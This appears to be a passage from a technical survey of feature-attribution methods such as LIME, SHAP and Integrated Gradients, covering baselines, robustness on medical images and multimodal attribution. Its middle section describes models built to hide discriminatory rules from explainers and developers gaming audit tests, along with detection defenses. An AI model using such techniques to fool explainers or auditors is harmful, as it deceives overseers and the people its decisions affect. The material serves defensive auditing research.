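| Anchors | 20% | 89% |
| Gradient search | 79% | 91% |

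Larger sets were more reliable, but a set that keeps 79 percent of a photograph explains little. SST cannot explain a model already in use, and training with it reduced accuracy on ImageNet by 4.7 percentage points.

The results also depended heavily on how "enough" was defined. For handwritten digits, the sets from Anchors were enough in 98 percent of cases when the other pixels changed slightly, 91 percent when they were random, and 16 percent when they were all zero. Sets that look alike can also differ in reliability. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) gives an example in which LIME and SHAP select largely the same features, but revealing up to two more features is much more likely to change the prediction for one set than for the other.

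Searching for the smallest set of features also discards redundant evidence. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) considers an image with two patches, either of which is enough for the prediction. A method that looks for the smallest sufficient region keeps only one patch, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the other had no influence.

### When the reason is a zero

A lender might use the risk score 2 − 2*g*, where *g* is 1 if an applicant has a guarantor and 0 otherwise. An applicant without a guarantor scores 2, the highest possible risk.

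| Method | Attribution for having no guarantor |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients or Kernel SHAP, zero baseline | 0 |
| Captum's LIME, zero baseline | 0 |
| Kernel SHAP, background in which 80 percent have a guarantor | +1.6 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline with a guarantor | +2 |
| LIME's own library, guarantor entered as a category | about +2 |

When a feature's value is 0, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline both give it an attribution of exactly zero, however steep the slope, because they multiply the slope by the value. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that gradient times input implicitly uses a zero baseline, and defends that choice as reasonable, "although arbitrary", because many networks give an output near zero when every input is zero.

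That defense fails when zero is a meaningful value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes a hypothetical patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives this patient's blood sugar no importance. Any other single baseline has the same problem for patients whose value matches it. Averaging over many baselines from real data reduces the problem, though positive and negative contributions can then cancel.

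For tabular data, LIME's library can attribute a prediction to something an applicant lacks, because it turns each category into a feature that is on when a record has the same value as the applicant's record. LIME can therefore switch off "no guarantor". For text, LIME only removes words that are present, so it cannot show that a spam filter reacted to the absence of the recipient's name.

SHAP can give scores to absent words if its background consists of real documents. In a linear model, a word with a weight of 3 that occurs in 10 percent of documents contributes 3 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.3 when it is absent. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a message that uses 100 of them could have 9,900 such scores. A top-ten list would omit nearly all of them, however large their total.

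Anyone ranking features should first add up the attributions of one-hot columns that encode the same feature. Suppose a linear model gives weights of −1 to salaried, 0 to self-employed and +1 to retired applicants, who make up 70, 20 and 10 percent of the background data. A retired applicant's SHAP values for the three columns are +0.7, 0 and +0.9. Adding 1 to every weight and subtracting 1 from the model's constant term changes no real prediction, because everyone has exactly one occupation. But the SHAP values become 0, −0.2 and +1.8, although their total is still 1.6.

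Unlike a table, an image has no column that can record a feature's absence. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to detect whether an image contained a green pixel. On an image without one, Integrated Gradients highlighted only the red and blue pixels, which were equally common in both classes. To reveal the role of green, they explained the "no green" output on an image that did contain a green pixel, and that pixel received a negative score.

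They also found signs that large image classifiers use the absence of features. For each unit near the end of the network VGG19, they took the images that activated the unit most and pasted in a patch that suppressed it. Average activation fell from 2.98 to 0.94 with this patch and to 2.68 with a random one.

In another experiment, Hesse and colleagues trained networks on skin-lesion images in which a colored patch appeared beside every benign lesion but no malignant ones. A common remedy is to penalize the network during training whenever the explanation for "benign" highlights the patch. A network trained this way still treated the lack of a patch as evidence of cancer. It recognized 88 percent of malignant lesions without a patch, but only 17 percent of those with one. Also penalizing the patch's attribution for "malignant" raised the 17 percent to 43 percent. Hesse and colleagues conclude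 that this largely removed the bias, since average accuracy on images without patches matched that of a network trained on unbiased data. The remaining gap between 88 and 43 percent suggests that the network still relied partly on the patch.

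## Can an explanation be manipulated?

Hesse and colleagues trained a skin-lesion network so that its explanations for "benign" would no longer highlight a colored patch, but the network still relied on the patch. They were trying to remove a bias. Someone else could create the same mismatch on purpose to hide one. Three weaknesses of attribution methods make this possible:

- Many queries are off-distribution inputs. LIME and Kernel SHAP query a model about people who could not exist, and its answers may differ from its decisions about real people.
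- The choice of baseline is free, and swapping one reasonable baseline for another can change the leading reason for a decision.
- The slope of a curved model can change sharply between almost identical inputs, so their gradient explanations can differ even if the predictions match.

A model's owner can exploit the first weakness to misrepresent how the model makes decisions. In tests reported in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023), models hid their reliance on race or gender from LIME and SHAP while still following the discriminatory rule in 83 to 100 percent of real cases.

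Someone who submits an input, such as a scan, can alter it. Sarpong and Commey summarize work in which nearly imperceptible changes to typical inputs greatly altered gradient explanations but barely changed the predictions.

An analyst can mislead without changing the model or the input, by computing several explanations and reporting only the most convenient. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines this problem for counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different decision. Several counterfactuals can be valid for the same decision, and so can several attributions. For the refused applicant at the start, an analyst could name either late payments or revolving credit as the main reason, and both calculations would be correct. Testing the model can't expose this selection, so a reviewer needs to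 know which explanations the analyst computed but didn't report.

### Detecting a manipulated model

Carmichael and Scheirer look for models whose answers to an explainer's queries don't fit their decisions about similar real cases. They assume that the auditor can submit inputs and see final decisions, but does not know what type of model is behind them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect realistic cases and record the model's decision on each.
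2. For each new input, find the 15 most similar cases. Let *d*₁ be the distance to the farthest one with the same decision as the new input, and *d*₂ the distance to the farthest one with the opposite decision. The input's score is *d*₂/(*d*₁ + *d*₂).
3. Score the explainer's queries and a separate set of real cases. If the queries score much lower on average, flag the model.
4. To explain a decision, discard the queries with low scores, generate replacements, and run LIME or SHAP on what remains.

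The score is 1 if all 15 neighbors received the same decision as the input, and 0 if none did. An unmanipulated model also produces some low scores near its cutoff, where similar people receive different decisions. The third step accounts for this by comparing the queries with real cases.

Carmichael and Scheirer tested the procedure on COMPAS, German Credit, and Communities and Crime, a data set for predicting violent-crime rates in US communities. The table shows how much lower the average score was for explainer queries than for real cases.

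| Data set and explainer | Unmanipulated model | Manipulated models |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, LIME | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| COMPAS, SHAP | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German Credit, LIME | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| German Credit, SHAP | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime, LIME | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime, SHAP | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

Any threshold between 0 and 0.12 separates the two groups for SHAP, but for LIME the threshold has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12. Both LIME figures had a standard deviation of 0.01 over ten trials, so a single audit could easily land on the wrong side of the threshold. The safe range comes from the same experiments, so an auditor facing a new model would not know it in advance. Carmichael and Scheirer attribute SHAP's wider margin to its more realistic queries.

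The repair in the fourth step mostly worked. One measure scores how highly an explanation ranks the feature that the model really used. For LIME on COMPAS, this score was 0.31 without manipulation, fell to 0.23 and 0.10 for two manipulated models, and returned to 0.30 and 0.31 after the repair. For SHAP on German Credit, it fell from 0.24 to 0.12 and then rose to 0.27. Carmichael and Scheirer report one exception among the ten manipulated cases. With LIME on Communities and Crime, the repair put the racial feature in second place more often, but not in first. The detection step still flagged that model.

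All of this depends on realistic reference data. Carmichael and Scheirer used a held-out part of each data set, so their reference cases resembled the model's real cases about as closely as possible. They acknowledge that such data can be expensive or hard to collect. On COMPAS, the scores were almost as accurate with a tenth of the data, so realism probably matters more than quantity.

They did not test an owner who manipulates explanations only occasionally. They cite a study of Grad-CAM explanations which found that infrequent manipulation can be difficult to detect. That study compared the suspect model with 35 other networks and concluded that detection is hard without knowledge of the subject. Flagging a model for manipulation does not prove discrimination, since a company might disguise its model to protect trade secrets.

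### Keeping the queries close to real data

Another defense is to replace the unrealistic queries with more realistic ones. If a record describes a large house, ordinary SHAP can combine its size with a small house's price. In *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) instead draw altered records from generators that have learned how features vary together in the training data. They call the modified methods gLIME and gSHAP. They also tested IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by swapping in feature values from existing records.

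Their test was demanding because the adversary could use the same generators. They counted a deception as successful when the explanation did not rank the sensitive feature first.

- **gLIME** resisted deception much better than LIME on COMPAS and German Credit with two of the three generators, but did worse than LIME with the third.
- **gSHAP** worked best with a generator based on random forests, but was less robust than gLIME. It still mixes generated values with the applicant's own, which can produce impossible combinations.
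- **IME** was already fairly robust, and the best generator did not make it more so.

The new generators did not make gLIME considerably more robust on the Communities and Crime dataset. Many of the dataset's features are shares of one total, such as the percentages of a town's population in each racial group. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that the generators did not capture these strict relationships. Lenders' data can contain similar relationships, since a debt-to-income ratio has to match the debt and the income.

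Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja argue that a few explanations that the manipulation fails to distort are enough to alert a regulator. That is reasonable for their models, in which the sensitive feature decided every real case. With a subtler bias, though, the sensitive feature could rank first in a few explanations by chance.

The repair also affects explanations of unmanipulated models. gLIME's scores differed considerably from LIME's, though gSHAP's barely differed from SHAP's. With realistic queries, an explanation can also credit race in a model that uses only a correlated feature such as neighborhood, which is the same problem conditional SHAP has.

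Carmichael and Scheirer describe three other methods that reduce the same kind of deception. Neighborhood SHAP compares each person with similar records, though Carmichael and Scheirer consider it unclear how this affects the quality of explanations. CLIME restricts LIME's queries using rules written by experts, and it requires discrete data. EMaP alters inputs only in directions that preserve the overall shape of the data.

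### Combining LIME and SHAP

*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score because the two methods fail differently. LIME resists weaker adversaries but fails abruptly against stronger ones, while SHAP degrades earlier but more gradually. As the adversary improved, the product identified the important feature on COMPAS more reliably than either method alone.

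However, the adversaries were designed to deceive LIME or SHAP, and Chauhan and colleagues did not test one adapted to the combination. They acknowledge that this prevents a fair comparison. The product could be easy to defeat. It is close to zero whenever either score is, so hiding a feature from one method might be enough.

Multiplying the scores also loses their direction. Scores of −0.3 and −0.2 have a product of +0.06, as do scores of +0.3 and +0.2. Chauhan and colleagues justify the multiplication by stating that SHAP values lie between 0 and 1, but SHAP values can be negative or greater than 1. The product may still help to find a hidden feature, but it isn't an attribution that a lender could give to an applicant.

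### How stable are explanations of medical images?

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested ten explanation methods and eight networks on skin lesions, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. They measured how much the explanations changed after deliberate alterations to the images that were too small to see and left the prediction unchanged. They also tested lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise, which can occur in ordinary clinical use.

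In convolutional networks, the traditional design for image recognition, SmoothGrad held up best overall against deliberate changes. Its maps from before and after the changes had a visual similarity of 0.62 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 to 0.45 for the plain gradient. On a second measure, which compares highlighted regions rather than exact pixels, the plain gradient was often about as stable as SmoothGrad, so its maps could look quite different but still highlight roughly the same area. In vision transformers, a newer design, AttnLRP scored 0.53 to 1.00 for visual similarity, compared with 0.27 to 0.59 for its competitor, LibraGrad.

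The best method also depended on the kind of disturbance. These are the results for skin lesions with one network, ResNet50:

| Change to the image | SmoothGrad, visual | SmoothGrad, regions | Grad-CAM++, visual | Grad-CAM++, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Lower contrast | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Speckle noise | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

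Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, is the better choice here if the concern is differences between scanners, and SmoothGrad is better for tampering. SmoothGrad's results are almost the same in every row, which suggests some of the change may come from the random noise it adds to each image. Running SmoothGrad twice on an unaltered image would show how much of the change comes from this noise.

Compression also reduced the network's accuracy from 91 percent to 77 percent, and speckle noise reduced it to 73 percent. Some explanations should have changed in those two cases because the predictions did. Lower contrast reduced accuracy only to 90 percent, so changed predictions account for much less of the difference in explanations in that case.

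Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that the usual tests do not separate weaknesses of a method from weaknesses of the model. In one example, adding imperceptible random noise to copies of an image caused the model to misclassify about half of them. They therefore generate images that look like the original and receive a similar output score. They compared well-trained and poorly trained models on chest X-rays, handwritten digits and a set of everyday images. Under an older measure, guided backpropagation ranked third for the well-trained X-ray model and last for the poorly trained one. Under the new measure, the methods ranked in the same order for both models.

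A consistent order does not prove that the new measure is right. The measure uses the raw distance between two sets of attributions, so a method whose scores are all small can appear robust.

Robustness is also different from faithfulness. A method that returned the same map for every scan would be perfectly robust but would reveal nothing about the model. Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but the least faithful by their deletion-based measure. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less robust but more faithful. A hospital that chose SmoothGrad for its stability might therefore get more stable maps that reveal less about the model.

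Developers can instead train the model to have more stable explanations. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that adversarial training, which exposes a network to deliberately altered inputs, usually made its saliency maps more stable when the input changed, but could make them less stable across changes that preserved the prediction. Adding a step that smooths the network's internal signals improved stability, and people rated the resulting explanations more highly. Only someone who can retrain the model can use this approach.

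### Does agreement show that a model is honest?

LIME and Kernel SHAP both query a model on off-distribution inputs, so the same manipulation may mislead both. Suppose they agree on the top feature for 80 percent of unmanipulated models and 70 percent of manipulated ones. If an auditor starts with a 50 percent probability that a model is unmanipulated, agreement raises it only to 53 percent. If two methods had different weaknesses, and still agreed on 80 percent of unmanipulated models but only 10 percent of manipulated ones, agreement would raise it to 89 percent.

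Explanation methods used together may share the same weaknesses. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja cite a study in which retraining neural networks hid a feature's importance from several explanation methods at once, with little change in performance.

Measures of explanation quality can have the same weakness. This probably explains why AXE, which uses only real records, did better on manipulated models than measures based on altered inputs. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* reports that, in those tests, AXE gave true explanations average scores of at least 0.95 and false ones less than 0.80. This is good evidence that real records help, although the researchers constructed the competing explanations by hand, and each explanation named a single feature. The hidden rules also used only one feature, so a milder bias would probably produce a smaller gap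 in scores.

Disagreement is no better as a test of honesty, since LIME and SHAP often conflict on models that nobody has manipulated.

### What access to the model and its data adds

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should at least be able to query a model, partly because the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee covers only the inputs auditors submit. If they submit data for an applicant who could not exist, the model's output may be a poor guide to how it treats real applicants.

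Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that developers who know the tests can change a model's outputs on the test cases without fixing its flaws. They describe two further kinds of access:

- **The model's internals** allow auditors to compute gradients and to study components separately. An auditor could then check whether part of the system handles unusual inputs differently, instead of inferring this from outputs.
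- **Training data, code and documents** allow auditors to trace a problem to the data or to a design decision. They also provide material for the defenses above, which need realistic records. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want access to the training data of sensitive models to be a legal requirement.

An auditor may have to request the training data separately, because access to a model's internals typically does not include it. Neither form of access is a complete solution, because gradient explanations have their own weakness and an owner could supply a different model or edited records. The auditor therefore also needs proof that the material comes from the system in use.

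Companies may object that such access could leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tools remotely while the model stays on the company's servers, or having them work on site under confidentiality rules. Financial auditors already work under such rules, and international inspectors already examine nuclear facilities on site.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026) go further in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, arguing that no post hoc method can certify that a model's reasoning is fair. They argue that such fairness depends on what would happen if a person's protected attribute were different, which observed data cannot show without causal assumptions. An auditor can still change the race entered in a record and see whether the decision changes. But it is much harder to work out how the model would have treated the same person as a member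 of another group, because that person's income, address and schooling might also have been different.

An explanation can expose discrimination even if it can't certify fairness, but sometimes a simpler check works better. In the COMPAS tests by Carmichael and Scheirer, the hidden rule rated African American defendants as high risk and everyone else as low risk. Counting the model's real decisions by race would have revealed this. For a less extreme rule, the count would show a difference between groups but not its cause.

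## What changes when a model combines images, text and other data?

A hospital model might diagnose pneumonia from a chest X-ray, a doctor's note and a table of blood tests. Each kind of data is a modality, and a model that combines several is called multimodal. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all run on such models, and their results still depend on the baseline, the value function and the other choices that cause disagreement when the input is a single table or image. Multimodal models add the problem of putting scores for a scan, a note and a table on one scale.

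### Units and missing inputs

An entry in a table is usually a complete fact, such as the patient's age. A word often means little without its neighbors, and a square patch of an X-ray may show only part of a rib. An attribution of 0.05 therefore describes a different amount of information in each case. Researchers also choose different units. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) scores image patches and tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (Pollard and Wray, 2025) scores whole words and whole video frames, because these are the smallest units that mean something to a person.

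Removing a feature also means something different in each modality. Parcalabescu and Frank black out removed image patches and replace removed text tokens with a mask token. Pollard and Wray black out frames and replace words with spaces. Neither approach suits a blood test, for which zero may be an impossible value.

A model may react to a black patch meant to remove part of an image, because the patch is still image data. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, compared six ways of removing features on 100 questions about photographs. If a method removed the whole image perfectly, the model would give the same answer as it does from the text alone. They measured the gap between the two answers with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities. The gap was 0.37 when they made the model's attention skip the missing parts,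 2.72 with a black image and 3.27 with a gray one. The choice of method also changed their average score for reliance on text, from −0.33 to as low as −0.61. But all six methods ranked the questions in nearly the same order, with correlations of about 0.95 or more between their own method and the others, so comparisons between questions are safer to rely on than the scores themselves.

### Unequal numbers of features and the cost of sampling

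Suppose a model reads an image of 500 patches and a question of 10 words:

| | Patches | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 500 | 10 |
| Attribution of each | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.001 | 0.05 |

Suppose an attribution method gives a total credit of 0.5 to the 10 words of a text and 0.5 to the 500 patches of an image. The average credit per word is then 50 times the average per patch. The text would get 50 percent of the credit in a report based on sums and 98 percent in one based on averages. Cutting every patch into four, with each piece keeping a quarter of the credit, would leave the image's sum at 0.5 but lower its average from 0.001 to 0.00025.

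Sums have a different weakness because most measures add absolute values, so sampling errors accumulate instead of canceling. If the model ignored an image of 500 patches, but sampling gave each patch an error of about 0.001 in either direction, the image would still get a total of about 0.5.

Researchers try to keep the number of image features similar to the number of text features. Parcalabescu and Frank use more and smaller patches for longer texts, which gives 16 patches for most of their images. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues merge neighboring patches into roughly 16 larger ones. When they varied the number of image features from 12 to about 71, the order of their results hardly changed.

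Grouping also saves time. An image of 16 patches with a caption of 20 tokens has 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, combinations of present and missing features. For *p* features, Parcalabescu and Frank sample 2*p* + 1 combinations, which here gives only 73 for estimating 36 attributions. Pollard and Wray use 5,000 combinations per question, and the computation required limited them to 50 or 60 questions from each data set. In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) reviewed 55 publications and found that attempts to adapt model-agnostic methods to several modalities were few and often computationally demanding. Most of the publications relied instead on attention weights, which show how strongly a model links one token to another. They conclude that these explanations often miss part of how modalities interact.

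### Effects that exist only between modalities

Let *i* be 1 if the image is present and 0 if it is missing, and define *t* the same way for the text. The three models below all output 1 when both inputs are present and 0 when both are missing.

| Model | Shapley values (image, text) | Output without the image | Image alone | Text alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5*i* + 0.5*t* | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
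| *i*·*t* | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *i* + *t* − *i*·*t* | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Removing the image halves the first model's output, reduces the second's to zero and leaves the third's unchanged. Yet Shapley values and Integrated Gradients each give the same attributions for all three models. The second model needs both inputs, as when a diagnosis requires both a shadow on the scan and a fever in the note. The third needs only one, as when the scan and the radiologist's report each show the disease.

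The last column is the cross-modal interaction, the part of the output that neither modality produces by itself:

interaction = *f*(both) − *f*(image only) − *f*(text only) + *f*(neither).

When a model's output depends on an interaction between two modalities, Shapley values give half of that effect to each. This can hide the difference between a model that combines the modalities and one that uses each separately. A measure based on information theory can hide this difference too. In *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025) generated outputs by either adding or multiplying two random inputs, and their measure gave each input about 50 percent in both cases. They count this as a success because the inputs are equally important. Their method estimates how much information comes only from the two inputs together,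 but the final score leaves that part out.

### Which output to explain

A model that writes text produces one token at a time, and each token can have its own explanation. If a model writes "no sign of pneumonia", an explanation of "pneumonia" may miss the finding, which depends on "no". Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues outline, but have not yet tested, a version of their method that explains every output token separately and keeps the earlier output fixed while it removes inputs. Once the model has written "no sign of", those words may influence the next one more than the scan does. The scan could then get little credit for "pneumonia" even if it determined the sentence as a whole.

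For multiple-choice questions, researchers must also choose which answer to explain. Pollard and Wray explain the score of the correct answer, while Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, explain the answer the model picked, relative to the alternatives. When the model is wrong, the two approaches therefore explain different answers.

### Several inputs in Captum

Captum accepts several inputs in one call, such as a scan, a note and a table, each with its own baseline, and returns a separate set of attributions for each. Integrated Gradients moves all the inputs away from their baselines together, so the attributions across all of them add up to the total change in output. Text enters the model as whole-number codes, for which gradients can't be computed. Captum can instead score the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model, and the user then adds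 up the scores in each list to get one score per token.

Users can also group features in Kernel SHAP and Shapley Value Sampling. If all the pixels form one group and all the words another, each modality becomes a single feature and there are only four combinations to test.

The user still has to choose the baselines and whether to add or average the scores. Captum's default baseline of zero is an especially poor choice for mixed data, since zero might be a black pixel in one input and an arbitrary token in another. The attributions also don't show interactions separately, but a developer can calculate an interaction by running the model on the four combinations and using the formula above.

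### The case against explaining each modality separately

Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, argues that researchers should stop using explanations designed for one modality to interpret multimodal models. In the paper's main example, a model is given a chest X-ray and a clinical note and predicts pneumonia, although a clinician sees no sign of it on the X-ray. The prediction is based on a phrase in the note, and the model makes no use of the X-ray. But one explanation highlights areas of the lungs and another highlights words in the note. Both look medically sensible, so a doctor would probably assume that the model had used the X-ray.

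The illustration is hypothetical and doesn't show that attribution methods generally fail on multimodal models. If a model ignores the scan, exact Shapley values, occlusion and Integrated Gradients all give every patch a score of zero. The misleading picture could still arise if software rescales each map separately, making the strongest patch look bright whether its score is 0.5 or 0.0001. It could also arise if the map shows attention weights, which can be high for parts of the image that don't affect the prediction. Putting both modalities on one scale would solve the first problem, and using a more faithful method would solve the second, without requiring a score for interactions.

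The evidence Agarwal cites for this failure in practice is also indirect. It comes from a review of language processing for radiology reports, so it provides little information about models that also process the scans.

Agarwal's argument is stronger for predictions that depend on a combination of inputs. In another example, a speaker says positive words in a sarcastic tone, and the model correctly classifies the remark as negative. A list of important words would miss the reason, because the tone changes what the words mean. The same problem arises with the models *i*·*t* and 0.5*i* + 0.5*t*, which even a correct attribution on one scale cannot distinguish.

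Agarwal proposes three requirements for multimodal explanations:

- **Modality influence.** If replacing a modality with a neutral input changes the output by Δ*f*, the explanation of that modality must change by at least αΔ*f* − β, where α and β are constants.
- **Synergistic faithfulness.** Keeping only the highlighted parts of a modality must preserve the output, and removing them must change it.
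- **Unified stability.** Small changes to one modality must not greatly alter its own explanation or those of the others.

An explanation with the error in the X-ray illustration would still meet the first requirement, because Δ*f* is zero when the model ignores the scan, so any change in the explanation is large enough. The requirement also doesn't distinguish *i*·*t* from 0.5*i* + 0.5*t*, because Shapley values satisfy it for both models with α = 0.5 and β = 0. The second requirement is too strict for a model that ignores the scan. Even a correct explanation fails, because removing parts of the scan never changes the output. In *Towards Trustworthy Multimodal AI Systems*, Agarwal has since announced a benchmark that will test whether explanations of vision-language models are faithful and help people make better decisions.

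### How large are the interactions?

How much separate explanations leave out depends on how strongly real models combine their inputs. Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, introduced a measure of this called InterSHAP. It treats each modality as one feature, so the number of patches or words doesn't matter. For one prediction from an image and a text, the formula amounts to

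InterSHAP = |interaction| / ( |image alone| + |text alone| + |interaction| ).

The three small models above score 0, 100 and 33 percent.

Wenderoth and colleagues trained networks on artificial data with two modalities. InterSHAP was 0.2 percent when one modality held all the information, 98.0 percent when neither was useful without the other, and 38.6 percent when both held the same information. The third small model also scores well above zero, because the formula ignores the sign of the interaction. A high score can therefore mean that the modalities duplicate each other, not that the model combines them.

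The formula is also harder to interpret with more than two modalities. In the test where the network needed every modality, InterSHAP fell to 88.8 percent with three and 64.1 percent with four. Part of the drop probably comes from the formula, which scores interactions in pairs and assigns the remainder to single modalities. If a model outputs 1 when all four modalities are present and 0 otherwise, no modality has any effect alone, but InterSHAP is only 67 percent. The same kind of model with three modalities gets 75 percent, which is lower than the network's 88.8 percent, so the formula can't explain the whole pattern.

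Some models trained on real data barely use interactions between data types. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports an InterSHAP of 5.78 percent on UR-FUNNY, a data set for detecting humor, and 1.34 percent on the hospital records in MIMIC. A training method designed to encourage interactions raised these figures only to 7.32 and 2.54 percent.

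*Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) also concludes that its models, which predict the survival of brain tumor patients from tissue images and gene activity, mostly add their signals together. The study explains the logarithm of the risk so that the output scale does not create interactions. In its worked example, the output is 1.05 with both modalities, 0.4 and 0.6 with each one alone, and 0 with neither. The study puts the interaction's share at 2.4 percent, but this counts only half of the interaction. The formula above gives 4.8 percent, so the example is still close to additive.

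For models like these, separate explanations on a common scale would lose little. Hasić and colleagues found much larger interactions when they tested a commercial model on 47 skin cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Their method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), works in three steps:

1. Image and text generators propose realistic edits until the model changes its answer.
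2. The original and edited versions of the image and text give four combinations, and the model scores each one.
3. The formulas in the table of small models split the change in log odds into image, text and interaction.

CMA and InterSHAP would split a single prediction identically if they used the same replacement inputs. CMA's contribution is to replace a modality with a realistic alternative that leads to a different answer. In the skin cases, interactions made up 28 to 38 percent of the total, depending on the length of the description.

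### Which patch interacts with which word?

Unlike InterSHAP and the three-way split, *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) shows which words combine with which parts of an image. It calculates an interaction for every pair of an image patch and a text token, which means 490 pairs for an image with 49 patches and a question with 10 tokens. At the paper's usual setting, this took 70 seconds per example on a laptop.

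A positive score means that the patch and word together raise the output more than they do separately. Wang and Wang calculate a synergy ratio by dividing the sum of the positive scores by the total size of all scores. The ratio was 0.54 for a correct diagnosis of a rare genetic syndrome from a photograph of the patient's face, and 0.46 for an incorrect one. But a low ratio doesn't mean the answer is wrong. A model correctly answered "no" to "Are both dogs white?" with a ratio of 0.41, while an incorrect answer, that a white bottle top was orange, had a ratio of 0.62. Wang and Wang chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases can't show how often each pattern occurs.

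The published procedure may estimate a related quantity, the Banzhaf interaction, instead of the Shapley interaction, because it draws random sets of features with equal probability. The paper also mentions sampling by set size, which could correct this if the software weights the sizes properly. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, deliberately use Banzhaf interactions to explain models that score how well an image matches a text. They also criticize ordinary saliency maps for overlooking interactions between the image and the text.

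### Do models rely on text more than images?

Early studies measured how much a model relied on each modality by removing or swapping it and recording the loss of accuracy. One found that text mattered more, and another found that images did. Parcalabescu and Frank attribute this disagreement to the use of accuracy. Suppose a model correctly says that a photograph of a dog doesn't match a caption about a cat. It will still say so without the photograph. Its accuracy is unchanged, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the photograph played no part.

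Their alternative, MM-SHAP, adds up the absolute Shapley values in each modality:

text share = Σ|φ| over text tokens / Σ|φ| over all tokens and patches.

In tests of six older vision-language models, CLIP relied about equally on images and text, LXMERT relied more on images, and four versions of ALBEF relied more on text. These models therefore showed no general bias toward text.

Amit and colleagues later tested four models on five benchmarks. Text had between 49 and 65 percent of the total, and more than half in every case but one. But these figures may not reflect how useful the text was. When the team replaced it with meaningless filler, its average share fell only from 57 to 52 percent.

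Hasić and colleagues found a stronger preference for text on OpenI, a collection of chest X-rays with reports. Text accounted for 72 percent of the attribution and images for 19 percent. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a report can state the finding directly. They had also trained this classifier with a false clue, adding a hospital's name to the images in 6 percent of the studies as a sign of abnormality. The shares above are for inputs without the name, and the image share rose to 78 percent when the classifier followed the clue. CMA and InterSHAP both separated these cases perfectly from the others, but there were at most ten of each. CMA could also locate the hospital's name.

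In the skin cases, the text share rose from 30 percent for the shortest descriptions to 53 percent for the longest, and the image share fell from 42 to 16 percent. The model may have relied more on longer descriptions because they contained more information.

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues ask a narrower question, which is whether a model gives the answer it would have given without seeing the image. For each set *S* of visible features, they calculate

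*v*(*S*) = KL(*p*text ‖ *p*none) − KL(*p*text ‖ *p*S),

where *p*text is the model's answer from the text alone, *p*none its answer with every feature removed and *p*S its answer from the set *S*. A feature's Shapley value is positive if it pulls the answer toward the text-only one. Their final score, called LPB for "language prior bias", averages the values for the words and for the image patches separately:

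LPB = average for words − [ softplus(−average for patches) − ln 2 ].

Softplus is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative numbers and close to the number itself for large positive ones. The second term rewards the model when the image shifts its answer away from the text-only answer.

Nine models answered questions about pictures that contradict common sense. When the answers were sorted by LPB, accuracy fell from 96 percent in the lowest tenth to 15 percent in the highest. Much of this relationship is built in, because the text-only answer on this benchmark is usually wrong, so a score that measures closeness to that answer will be high when the model is wrong. For one of the models, LPB also identified errors on two sets of ordinary questions, but only weakly, with AUC scores of 0.63 and 0.64 (chance is 0.5). The average LPB was negative for all nine models, so on average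 they used the images.

Training eight models to lower their LPB raised their accuracy by an average of 4.5 points over ordinary training. This is encouraging because the training questions came from a different data set than the test questions. But the test used the same kind of misleading picture, for which moving away from the text-only answer is usually right.

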